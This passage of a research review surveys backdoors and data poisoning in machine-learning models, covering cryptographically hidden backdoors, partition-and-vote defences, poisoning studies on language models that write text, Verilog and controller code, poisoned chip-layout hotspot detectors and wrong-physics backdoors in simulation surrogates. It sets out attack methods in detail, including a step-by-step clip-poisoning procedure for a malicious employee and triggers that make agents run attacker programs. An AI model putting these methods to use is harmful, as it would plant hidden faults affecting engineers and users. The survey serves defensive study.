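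Hiding a backdoor from someone who inspects the weights is harder, and the proof covers fewer models. One of these models computes the cosines of many random combinations of the inputs, then learns how much each cosine should count. An honest trainer draws the combinations from a Gaussian distribution, while a dishonest one uses a distribution that looks Gaussian but has a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the classification. Telling the two distributions apart is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for another simple network relies on the difficulty of the planted clique problem, which is finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network.

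The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A truthful, signed record of the training run would therefore look normal unless it also established where those numbers came from. One weakness of the backdoor is that anyone who sees both an input and its triggered version can copy the trigger, because subtracting one from the other gives the key.

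An engineer can still check a particular answer. Running the solver on a bracket containing the trigger would reveal the bracket's true stress, even though no test of the surrogate would reveal the backdoor. The danger is greatest when engineers act on the surrogate's prediction without running the solver, including when they reject a sound design because of it.

### Extensions to deeper networks

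*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof for inspected weights covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. Most useful surrogates have more layers. Later researchers extended the result to arbitrary networks using a very strong method of scrambling programs, which is still too slow for practical use.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) argue that the 2022 lattice construction hides the key but gives its holder no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better. Their own construction does give the trainer an advantage. For any input, the trainer can find a different input that produces almost the same output, while nobody else can efficiently find such a pair. A surrogate model with this backdoor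 could predict nearly the same stress for a weak bracket as for a sound one.

The proof requires whole-number inputs within a fixed range. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, and the later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the backdoored and honest models then differ statistically by at most about √(m/n), and the trainer's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m). If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the difference is at most about 0.1, so even a test with unlimited computing power would classify a model correctly at most about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bogdanov and colleagues note that an honest trainer could also use the secret to prove they trained the model, which a verifier could check with two queries.

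*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adapts the 2022 method to modern image classifiers. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger made a backdoored network classify ships as trucks 93% of the time. The same trigger worked on a clean network 33% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94% to 91%. A client with an honestly trained copy might notice the drop, but few clients would have one. In a similar test on images of blood cells, the attack succeeded 96% of the time and accuracy stayed at 98%.

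### Whether the cryptographic assumptions still hold

Three announcements in late 2026 could have undermined these theorems. In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, needs exponential time. None of the backdoor theorems assumes this hypothesis. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would break every one-way function, but the new algorithm is far slower. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, adds that the algorithm does not speed up every problem of the same general type as 3-SAT. The planted clique assumption concerns typical random cases, so a faster algorithm for the worst cases of 3-SAT does not refute it either.

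In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattice problems. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm exploits algebraic structure that designers build into some lattices to make encryption faster, and which generic lattices lack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports no improved attack on unstructured lattices and says that other results in the same collection strengthen the theory behind them. The new algorithm does not undermine the 2022 theorem, which assumes that problems on arbitrary lattices are hard.

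On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, but said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which aim to withstand quantum computers, are not among them. Someone building a signature-based backdoor can choose any secure signature scheme, so such backdoors remain possible as long as one scheme is secure. Companies that already sign engineering files are less free to switch schemes, because they may have to replace their existing keys and software.

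The assumptions have therefore not been refuted, although nobody has proved them. The proofs also concern what happens as models grow, so they do not guarantee that a backdoor in a particular small surrogate is hard to find.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A backdoored model must be accurate on most inputs, or the client would reject it after a simple accuracy test. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses this to remove some backdoors without detecting them. The software runs the suspect model on random inputs, few of which the attacker can have corrupted, and uses the outputs to compute the answer for the client's input without ever running the model on that input.

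The simplest version assumes that the true relationship is close to linear. To estimate the stress under a particular load, the software picks two random loads on a straight line with it, each of which is a typical input by itself. It runs the surrogate on both and extends the line through the two resulting stresses to the original load. It repeats this many times and takes the median, so that a few corrupted outputs do not spoil the estimate. This method needs no new training data, and the number of surrogate runs does not grow with the number of input variables.

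The 2022 paper had suggested a simpler defence, averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input. This fails if the trigger alters the input more than those changes do. An attacker who targets one input can also corrupt the answers for everything near it, whereas the 2024 method queries the model on inputs drawn from the whole range.

The method loses precision, because guaranteeing an answer within δ of the correct one requires a surrogate that is within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of input variables. In a linear analysis of a fixed bracket, for example, each component of the stress at a given point depends linearly on the loads. With three loads, guaranteeing an answer to within 6 megapascals requires a surrogate accurate to within 0.1 megapascals on most inputs. But an analyst could get the same answers from three solver runs, one for each load, so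 the method would save almost no work.

Stress does not depend linearly on shape. Another version handles polynomials of degree d in n variables, but it multiplies errors by a factor on the order of (nd²)^d, which is about 729,000 for a cubic polynomial in ten shape variables. A third version covers some yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. It uses the suspect model only to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates their weights from clean samples.

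In all three versions, the attacker can choose any model but not the physical relationship it should predict. The user must also know how the inputs are distributed and roughly what kind of relationship to expect. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such method can work for every distribution. A company that buys a surrogate from a partner may know which shapes it will submit, but it usually wants a surrogate because it doesn't know a simple formula for their stress.

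### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A company that trains its own model is in a stronger position, even if some of its data is poisoned. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training samples into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash of each sample determines its part, so adding or removing one sample does not change which part any other sample is in.

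Suppose the leading class has a votes and the runner-up has b. Adding or removing one sample affects one part, and therefore at most one vote. The worst outcome is that the vote moves from the leader to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After r such changes, the leader has at least a − r votes and the runner-up at most b + r. The leader still wins if

a − r > b + r, which means r < (a − b)/2.

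If r equals (a − b)/2 exactly, the result may be a tie, which a fixed rule decides.

For example, suppose 100 classifiers judge a bracket, and 62 vote "fail", 30 vote "pass" and eight vote to refer it to an engineer. Adding 15 poisoned samples to the data could at worst change the count to 47 against 45, so the answer would still be "fail". Sixteen could produce a tie, and 17 could reverse the result. Altering an existing sample counts as two changes, because the altered version may have a different hash and be assigned to another part of the data. The guarantee therefore covers at most seven altered samples.

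The calculation shows that the poison did not change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Splitting the data makes wrong answers more likely, because each classifier learns from less of it. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German road signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of added or removed samples at which half the test images still had a correct and guaranteed answer.

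| Dataset | Parts | Training images per part | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 55.90% | 4 |

The clean network in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reached 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the vote seems to lower accuracy there by more than 20 percentage points, though the networks differ. On the road signs, splitting the data into 100 parts instead of 50 lowered accuracy by 33 points and also weakened the guarantee, because the individual classifiers were right only 36% of the time and their votes were split among different classes. Splitting the enlarged bracket set of 2,138 designs into 100 parts would leave about 21 designs in each, which is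 probably far too few.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean samples to make a correct prediction, a learner trained on N samples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. A bracket classifier that needed 200 clean designs could then tolerate about ten poisoned designs in a training set of 2,138. If the conjecture is true, no defence can beat voting by more than a constant factor.

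Some improvement is possible within that limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each sample to several classifiers in a planned pattern, which strengthens the guarantee. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each classifier can withstand. An attacker may need two or three false labels to change one classifier's vote, so the ensemble can withstand more false labels than the simple formula suggests.

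The largest gain comes from trusting part of the data. If an attacker can change only the labels, every classifier can learn from all the images, and only the labels need to be split among them. With 100 parts, Levine and Feizi's version reached 96.76% accuracy on the road signs, and its predictions for half the test images withstood 50 false labels. An engineering company could be in a similar position if it generated the bracket shapes itself and bought only the stress results.

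### Applying the guarantee to a partner's data

The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger would not work without poisoned training data. But it always requires a limit on the number of poisoned samples. That limit is reasonable to assume for an intruder who edits a few records or for one contributor to an open design contest, but not for a partner that supplies the whole dataset. Experiments are needed to find how few samples an attacker needs.

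A company with several suppliers can instead train a separate classifier on each supplier's data. The formula then gives the number of dishonest suppliers the vote can tolerate, however many samples each one poisons. If nine suppliers' classifiers vote seven to two, two dishonest suppliers could at most narrow the vote to five to four. *CARVY-FL* (2026) applies a similar idea to federated learning, in which organisations train a model together without pooling their data. It divides the participants into separate groups that vote, and calculates the accuracy that remains if a given number of participants are malicious.

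Most bracket surrogates predict a stress, so a vote between classes does not work directly, but the company could take the median prediction instead. If ten of 101 models are changed, the median stays between the 41st and 61st of the original predictions, ranked by size. If those two predictions are 930 and 960 megapascals, the bracket fails the limit of 903 whatever the ten models predict.

Either method fails if one poisoned sample can reach several parts. Scaling all the data by a shared average would allow this, so Levine and Feizi calculate such values separately for each part. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the guarantee to connected data, such as networks of linked items, as long as each item that might be poisoned affects only one part. Items known to be clean don't have to be divided among the parts, so a company could add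 its own trusted simulations to every part.

Engineering datasets often break this condition because they derive from the same sources. Several of the public bracket datasets derive from the same contest entries, and a synthetic generator trained on one poisoned entry could spread that entry's influence through thousands of new designs. Two suppliers who both used that generator would count as one in the vote. Accurate provenance records would let the company identify such datasets and put them in the same part.

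## Experiments with poisoned text and code datasets

The guarantees from voting depend on how many samples an attacker can poison, so it matters how few poisoned samples an attack needs. Most experiments on this use large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Engineers use these models to write circuit descriptions and machine-control programs. Much of the models' training data comes from public sources that nobody has vetted.

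### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), then the largest experiment on poisoned training text. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

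A poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. This behaviour does little harm, but researchers can measure it during training. Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses among at each step. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then visibly garbled.

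The attack failed at every size with 100 documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000. As a share of the training data, that is:

- 600 million parameters: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%, or one token in about 29,000
- 13 billion parameters: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%, or one token in about 620,000

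The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Graphs in Anthropic's summary of the study show that 250 poisoned documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, where the poison was least diluted. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

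Souly and colleagues then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. Each sample was less effective when many were included in the same training step, perhaps because a model needs several successive updates to learn the behaviour.

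### Fine-tuning and later clean training

Engineering companies seldom train a language model from scratch and are more likely to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, so that a trigger made it answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

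They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, mattered more than dataset size. In the 1,000-example dataset, raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

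Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors by varying amounts. In Pythia, their success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. In Llama, it fell almost to zero when the model was trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on about 100,000 clean ones.

Simulated safety training weakened the planted behaviour faster. The researchers trained the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, the opposite of that behaviour. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. However, a company that does not know what an attacker has planted cannot choose examples that counter it so precisely.

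### Why the count matters more than the percentage

If the attack had needed the same percentage of the training data at every model size, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would have taken about 5,400 documents instead of 250. Because the number needed stays constant, a dataset does not become safer as it grows. If a company pools its data with ten partners, an attacker needs no more poisoned examples than before and has ten more organisations through which to insert them.

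This is consistent with the conjecture, described earlier, that more clean data lets a learner withstand more poison, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence and these models had no defence.

Dilution does help against general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction ε of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. The results roughly fitted

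Δ ≈ Cε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and the length of training. Halving the corrupted fraction therefore reduces the damage. They prove that a would normally equal 2 if the training objective changed smoothly with ε. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, which they attribute to data in which rare examples carry much of the information. The difference from backdoors probably arises because clean text corrects random errors but almost never contains the trigger, so it does not teach the model to respond normally to it.

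Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to the poison. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the dataset, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page was included could add more poison by making the page longer. This is reassuring for text collected from the web, but much less so for a partner's dataset, which is certain to be included.

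### Harmful behaviour and full safety training

The 2025 study left open whether the pattern holds for larger models, for more harmful behaviour, and after full safety training. Two studies in 2026 addressed harmful behaviour and later training, but both trained models with fewer than 13 billion parameters.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Three stages of clean training then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poison was meant to make them run a program of the attacker's choice on the user's machine. Each agent had 32 attempts at every test prompt, and the researchers counted a success if it ran the program at least once. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the success rate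 was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string hidden in other text, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. In the largest model, the last two stages of clean training hardly changed the rate for the natural trigger.

Hu and colleagues used 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times as much as in the 2025 study, so their results do not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant such a behaviour. When they cut the poison to 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model responded to the rare string on 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single run and is uncertain, since 20 times as much poison produced only 0.8%. They did not test the more effective natural trigger at these lower rates.

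*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend with model size. The study planted a preference for one of two competing companies or brands, with no trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. With 0.1% poison, every model favoured the chosen name about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean fine-tuning, the gap was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. A mild preference may be easier to overwrite than a distinct response to a trigger. The two studies also used different poison and later training, so it is unclear whether larger models generally keep more of what an attacker plants.

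Before fine-tuning, however, the results from Graf and colleagues' models fit the idea that the count matters. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% poison was trained on about as much poisoned text (284,000 tokens) as a 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% (260,000 tokens). The larger model's preferences shifted by 11.1 points and the smaller model's by 9.5. With ten times as much poison in each, the shifts were 17.6 and 18.6 points.

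Ordinary tests of ability would not have exposed these backdoors. Hu and colleagues' largest models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks when trained on poisoned data and 58.3% when trained on clean data. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes 12 open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data that was 1% poisoned. Their scores on three benchmarks differed from those of the original models by an average of 1.0 point, and never by more than 3.4 points.

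### Poisoned code for chips and controllers

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, and software turns the description into a chip layout. After making the chip, a company cannot patch a faulty circuit the way it can patch software.

In *RTL-Breaker*, Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) ran the first poisoning experiment on a model that writes Verilog. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on public circuit code, with four or five poisoned examples for every 95 clean ones. The triggers in their five case studies were a word in the request, a comment, a module name, a signal name and a structural feature of the code. One poisoned memory returned a false value at a single address. A buffer silently dropped one value, and a circuit that shares a resource among several users allocated it unfairly when certain requests coincided.

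A poisoned adder always gave the right sum but used a slower design. A functional test could not expose it, though a timing check might. The attacks also did not show up on VerilogEval, the usual benchmark for such models. Mankali and colleagues compare pass rates in two cases, and the poisoned model's was 95% and 97% of the clean model's. They show examples of poisoned designs but do not measure how often each trigger works.

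In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on 12,000 examples, about 600 (5%) of them poisoned. The malicious designs contained a small hidden register that copied an input, which could leak data but left the circuit's outputs correct. Across three kinds of trigger and VerilogEval's 156 tasks, the attack succeeded 89% of the time on average. The poisoned models passed the functional tests about as often as clean ones, and sometimes more often.

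*Watch Out Your Industrial Copilots*, by An, Liu and colleagues, applies the idea to programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. They designed six patterns of malicious logic for controller programs and used them to build poisoned training samples. Siemens already sells assistants that write such programs, so this kind of poisoning could affect physical equipment as well as chips.

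### Filtering and deduplication

Developers filter web text before training, mainly to improve its quality. To estimate how much planted text would survive this filtering, Graf and colleagues replaced the comments on archived web pages with poisoned ones and processed the pages with the public tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
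| The comment survives extraction of the page's text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

Deduplication made no difference because the tool compares whole documents, and pages that share a planted comment still differ elsewhere. The three filters together let through 5.5% of the poisoned pages, or about one in 18. Since the attack needs a fixed number of documents, an attacker can compensate by planting 18 times as many. Placing 250 poisoned pages would mean trying about 190,000 random pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

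Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted false claims remained. The poison in the 250-document study was gibberish, so rewriting would probably have removed it. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison was ordinary prose, which is hard for a filter to detect. They conclude that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document.

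Filtering code has had similarly limited success. Mankali and colleagues tried removing all comments from the training data, since a comment can contain a trigger, but this cut the model's pass rate by a factor of 1.62. *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that scores the wording of each request and rejects circuits whose data flow resembles a known hardware Trojan (malicious circuitry hidden in a chip). In tests on two models, of 13 and 14 billion parameters, filtering alone lowered attack success from 94% to 91% in one and from 96% to 94% in the other.

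The researchers generated all their malicious samples from 70 originals, so the filter had probably trained on samples very similar to the planted Trojans, which makes this a poor result. Rezakhani and colleagues do not report how many poisoned examples the filter missed, but the GPT-3.5 Turbo results suggest a few dozen could be enough.

Defences that act when someone uses the model did better. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results as averages across the three models, and Rezakhani and colleagues' results for both models.

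| Defence | Tested by | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Rezakhani and colleagues | 94%, 96% | 91%, 94% |
| Rewriting each request | Rezakhani and colleagues | 94%, 96% | 37%, 40% |
| Filtering and rewriting | Rezakhani and colleagues | 94%, 96% | 33%, 37% |
| Deleting the five most unusual words | Yang and colleagues | 89% | 60% |
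| Translating the request into Chinese and back | Yang and colleagues | 89% | 69% |
| Rewriting each request | Yang and colleagues | 89% | 24% |
| Comparing the full request with a stripped version | Yang and colleagues | 89% | 2% |

Deleting unusual words worked better on a second benchmark, lowering attack success to 12%, because the requests were shorter and the trigger made up more of the text. Rewriting can fail when the new wording keeps the trigger's meaning, since some models also respond to synonyms.

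Yang and colleagues developed the comparison method. A small model reduces the request to its functional requirements, such as the type and width of a counter. The code model then predicts each token twice, once from the full request and once from the reduced one. When the two predictions differ sharply, the software relies mainly on the second. This suppresses a trigger without identifying it, if the attacker has hidden it in words about style or quality. One of Mankali and colleagues' triggers was a choice about the circuit's clock, which is a functional requirement, so the reduced request would probably still contain it. The method also needs the model's raw scores for each possible token, which a commercial service may not give its customers.

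## Experiments with poisoned simulation and chip-layout data

An engineering company can check much of its training data by rerunning the simulations that produced it, which isn't possible with ordinary text. This exposes poisoned samples whose recorded results are false, but not those whose results are true, and it can miss a result that is right for a different viscosity or load.

### Correctly labelled poison in chip layouts

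Chip makers print circuit patterns with light. Where metal shapes are very small or close together, diffraction can make the printed shapes break, or merge and cause short circuits. A part of the layout prone to such defects is called a lithographic hotspot. Design teams look for hotspots by cutting the layout into small square clips and simulating how each would print. The simulation is slow, so researchers have trained neural networks to identify which clips contain hotspots.

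In 2020, Liu, Tan and colleagues, in *Poisoning the (Data) Well in ML-Based CAD*, ran the first poisoning experiment on such a detector. Their attacker is an employee who draws layouts and wants faulty ones to reach production. The employee does not control the training, but the company includes the employee's clips in the training data, with labels from the simulator. The attack works as follows:

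1. The employee picks a small metal shape that already occurs in the company's layouts. This is the trigger.
2. The employee adds it to harmless clips, at least 65 nanometres from any other metal, so that it breaks no design rule and leaves the circuit unchanged. The employee keeps only the clips that the simulator still finds harmless.
3. Once the company is using the detector, the employee adds the same shape to a clip that contains a hotspot.

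The researchers added 7,586 poisoned clips to 177,218 clean ones, an increase of 4.3%. The detector trained on this data classified 97% of the hotspots that contained the shape as harmless. On ordinary clips, it was no less accurate than a detector trained only on clean data, which recognised 95% of hotspots and 82% of harmless clips.

Rechecking the labels does not reveal the poisoning because every label is correct, and the poisoned clips really are harmless when simulated. The attacker chooses clips so that the added shape appears only in harmless ones. The network therefore learns to treat the shape as evidence that a clip is harmless and gives it more weight than the real signs of a hotspot.

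In *Training Data Poisoning in ML-CAD*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2020) extended the experiment to a deeper network, which passed every hotspot that contained the trigger. When they varied the amount of poison, the trigger had almost no effect at 0.05% of the clean data (about 90 clips) and worked nearly every time at 3% (about 5,300 clips). The detector began to make mistakes at 0.1% with one trigger shape and 0.3% with another. These thresholds are rough because each comes from a single training run. The researchers kept the amount of clean data the same, so the experiment did not test whether the number of poisoned clips matters more than their share, as it did in the 250-document study.

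Making and checking one poisoned clip took about 0.9 seconds, so an employee could prepare 5,300 in about 80 minutes on one processor core. When Liu and colleagues plotted the training data so that similar clips lay close together, the poisoned clips were mixed in with the rest, but they formed separate groups in a plot of the poisoned network's internal activity. This separation might help detect poisoned clips, but the researchers left that for later work.

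### Defending the hotspot detector

Liu and colleagues argue that the leading defences for image classifiers do not suit layouts, because the labels are correct and the trigger looks like any other piece of metal. They also argue against a defence that retrains the model on noisy images, because adding random noise to a layout makes it an invalid design. They did not run any of these defences. *RTLGuard* (2026), which concerns language models that write circuit descriptions, notes that methods for repairing a poisoned model typically need a large amount of clean data, and chip designers have very little.

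A defender can remove the bias by simulating more clips, without knowing which clips were poisoned or what the trigger shape looks like. Software makes small changes to the training clips and simulates each new version to get its label. Some changes turn a harmless clip into a hotspot. If the original contained the trigger shape, the new hotspot does too, so the shape no longer predicts either label. In a 2020 experiment, adding this kind of data cut attack success from 84% to almost zero.

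The method works because the simulator can label any new layout. A company that buys labelled data without the simulator cannot use this method. The method also takes some of the time that the neural network was meant to save. Labelling ten new versions of each of the 177,218 clips, at 0.9 seconds per clip, would take about 18 days on one core, though a company could divide the work among many cores.

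The other successful defence uses provenance. Liu and colleagues imagined three design teams, one with a malicious member, and trained a separate detector on each team's clips. The malicious team's detector missed 99% of triggered hotspots in one test, but a majority vote of the three missed only 7% to 15%, depending on the network and the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary clips stayed about the same. The vote still fails when an honest team's detector is also wrong, because two of the three votes are then wrong.

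Like the vote between suppliers' classifiers described earlier, this defence depends on knowing who contributed each clip. If the company mixed the clips before dividing them into three, each detector would train on some of the poisoned clips and might learn the trigger. The researchers could not say whether design companies keep records of each clip's contributor.

### Valid solutions for the wrong parameter

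Engineers often run a solver on the same case several times with different physical parameters, such as viscosity, and store the results together. In *Wrong-Physics Backdoors in Neural PDE Operators*, Liu and Liang (2026) show how an attacker could poison a surrogate model trained on such an archive by changing which stored result goes with which input.

Their surrogates are neural operators, which predict a whole field from another field, for example the velocity at every point of a fluid from its velocity at the start. Let z be one physical case, R(z) the input stored for it, and G(z, λ) the solver's solution when the parameter is λ. T is the operation that adds a trigger to the input. If λ is the intended parameter and λ′ the wrong one, the attacker replaces some of the clean pairs with poisoned ones:

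clean pair: (R(z), G(z, λ))
poisoned pair: (T(R(z)), G(z, λ′))

A surrogate f trained on the mixture learns both relationships:

f(R(z)) ≈ G(z, λ)
f(T(R(z))) ≈ G(z, λ′)

The attacker needs permission to edit the archive and a way to tell which results belong to the same case, such as a sample number. The attacker does not need to run the solver, because the wrong solution is already in the archive. Suppose an archive holds every bracket solved under vertical loads of 35.6 and 20 kilonewtons. A bracket with a peak stress of 950 megapascals at the higher load has a peak of 534 megapascals at the lower one. A surrogate that predicts 534 for the higher load when the trigger is present would pass a bracket that should fail the limit of 903 megapascals.

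The trigger in these experiments was a small, smooth bump added to the input. In the one-dimensional problems it noticeably changed about five of the 64 grid points.

Liu and Liang ran 476 campaigns, each a combination of equation, type of surrogate and attack settings, and trained three surrogates in each. 300 campaigns tested the attack and 176 were controls. They divided the campaigns equally among four equations: Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow; advection-diffusion, which describes how a substance drifts and spreads; the Navier-Stokes equations, which govern real fluids; and Poisson's equation, which describes steady states. The table gives the main results for the first three and for two widely used types of neural operator, the Fourier neural operator (FNO) and DeepONet. Distances are percentages of the larger solution's size.

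| Equation | Surrogate | Share of pairs poisoned | Error without trigger | Triggered inputs closer to the wrong solution | Distance from wrong solution | Distance from right solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | FNO | 40% | 0.7% | 100% | 0.8% | 75.9% |
| Burgers | DeepONet | 50% | 22.2% | 100% | 3.1% | 76.3% |
| Advection-diffusion | FNO | 40% | 0.3% | 100% | 0.6% | 87.6% |
| Advection-diffusion | DeepONet | 50% | 8.4% | 100% | 1.7% | 87.0% |
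| Navier-Stokes | FNO | 30% | 1.9% | 100% | 3.7% | 26.2% |
| Navier-Stokes | DeepONet | 50% | 5.0% | 86.5% | 18.1% | 28.1% |

The attack was most convincing with FNO. The DeepONet surrogate for Burgers' equation had a 22% error even without the trigger, so a customer would probably have rejected it.

These settings favour the attacker, because the poison makes up 30% to 50% of the data and the wrong parameter is at least 40 times the right one. In some cases, much less poison and a much smaller parameter error were enough. With FNO on Burgers' equation, 50 poisoned pairs in 1,000 made the surrogate respond to the trigger as if the viscosity were five times too high. Its triggered outputs were 3.1% from the wrong solution and 30.9% from the right one, and its error on clean inputs was only 0.5%. DeepONet was more resistant on the Navier-Stokes equations. When the wrong viscosity was 0.05 instead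 of 0.15, its triggered outputs stayed closer on average to the right solution at every setting tried.

The trigger also has to be strong enough for the surrogate to detect. When the researchers made the bump very faint, the same FNO surrogate switched to the poisoned behaviour on only 1% of triggered inputs, even with 40% of the pairs poisoned. Its error on clean inputs rose to 10.7%, presumably because it could not distinguish clean inputs from triggered ones and learned a compromise between the two outputs. Making the trigger too faint can therefore make the poisoning easier to notice in an ordinary accuracy test.

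### What the controls rule out

A surrogate might drift towards the wrong solution simply because the trigger confuses it or because some of its training data are wrong. Liu and Liang tested these explanations by leaving out parts of the attack. For FNO on Burgers' equation, with 40% of pairs altered, they found:

- **Trigger with the right solution.** The surrogate ignored the trigger, and its error on clean inputs was 0.6%, almost the same as under the full attack.
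- **Wrong solution without a trigger.** Error on clean inputs rose to 24.4%, which an accuracy test would catch.
- **Trigger with the wrong-parameter solution of a different case.** Every triggered answer was closer to the wrong solution than to the right one, but still 35.9% away from it.
- **Wrong-parameter solution of a different case, without a trigger.** Error on clean inputs was 33.9%.

Only the full attack produced accurate solutions for the wrong parameter while leaving ordinary accuracy intact. The third control scored 100% on the measure of success, although its answers were far from any real solution of the case, so that measure can be misleading on its own.

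### Why plausibility checks pass

A typical plausibility check tests whether a predicted flow is smooth and behaves like a solution of the equation. Triggered answers from the successful attacks pass because each is very close to a genuine solution of that equation. The surrogate also passes an accuracy test on clean data, as other backdoored models do. Neither test checks whether a triggered answer is right for the given case and viscosity.

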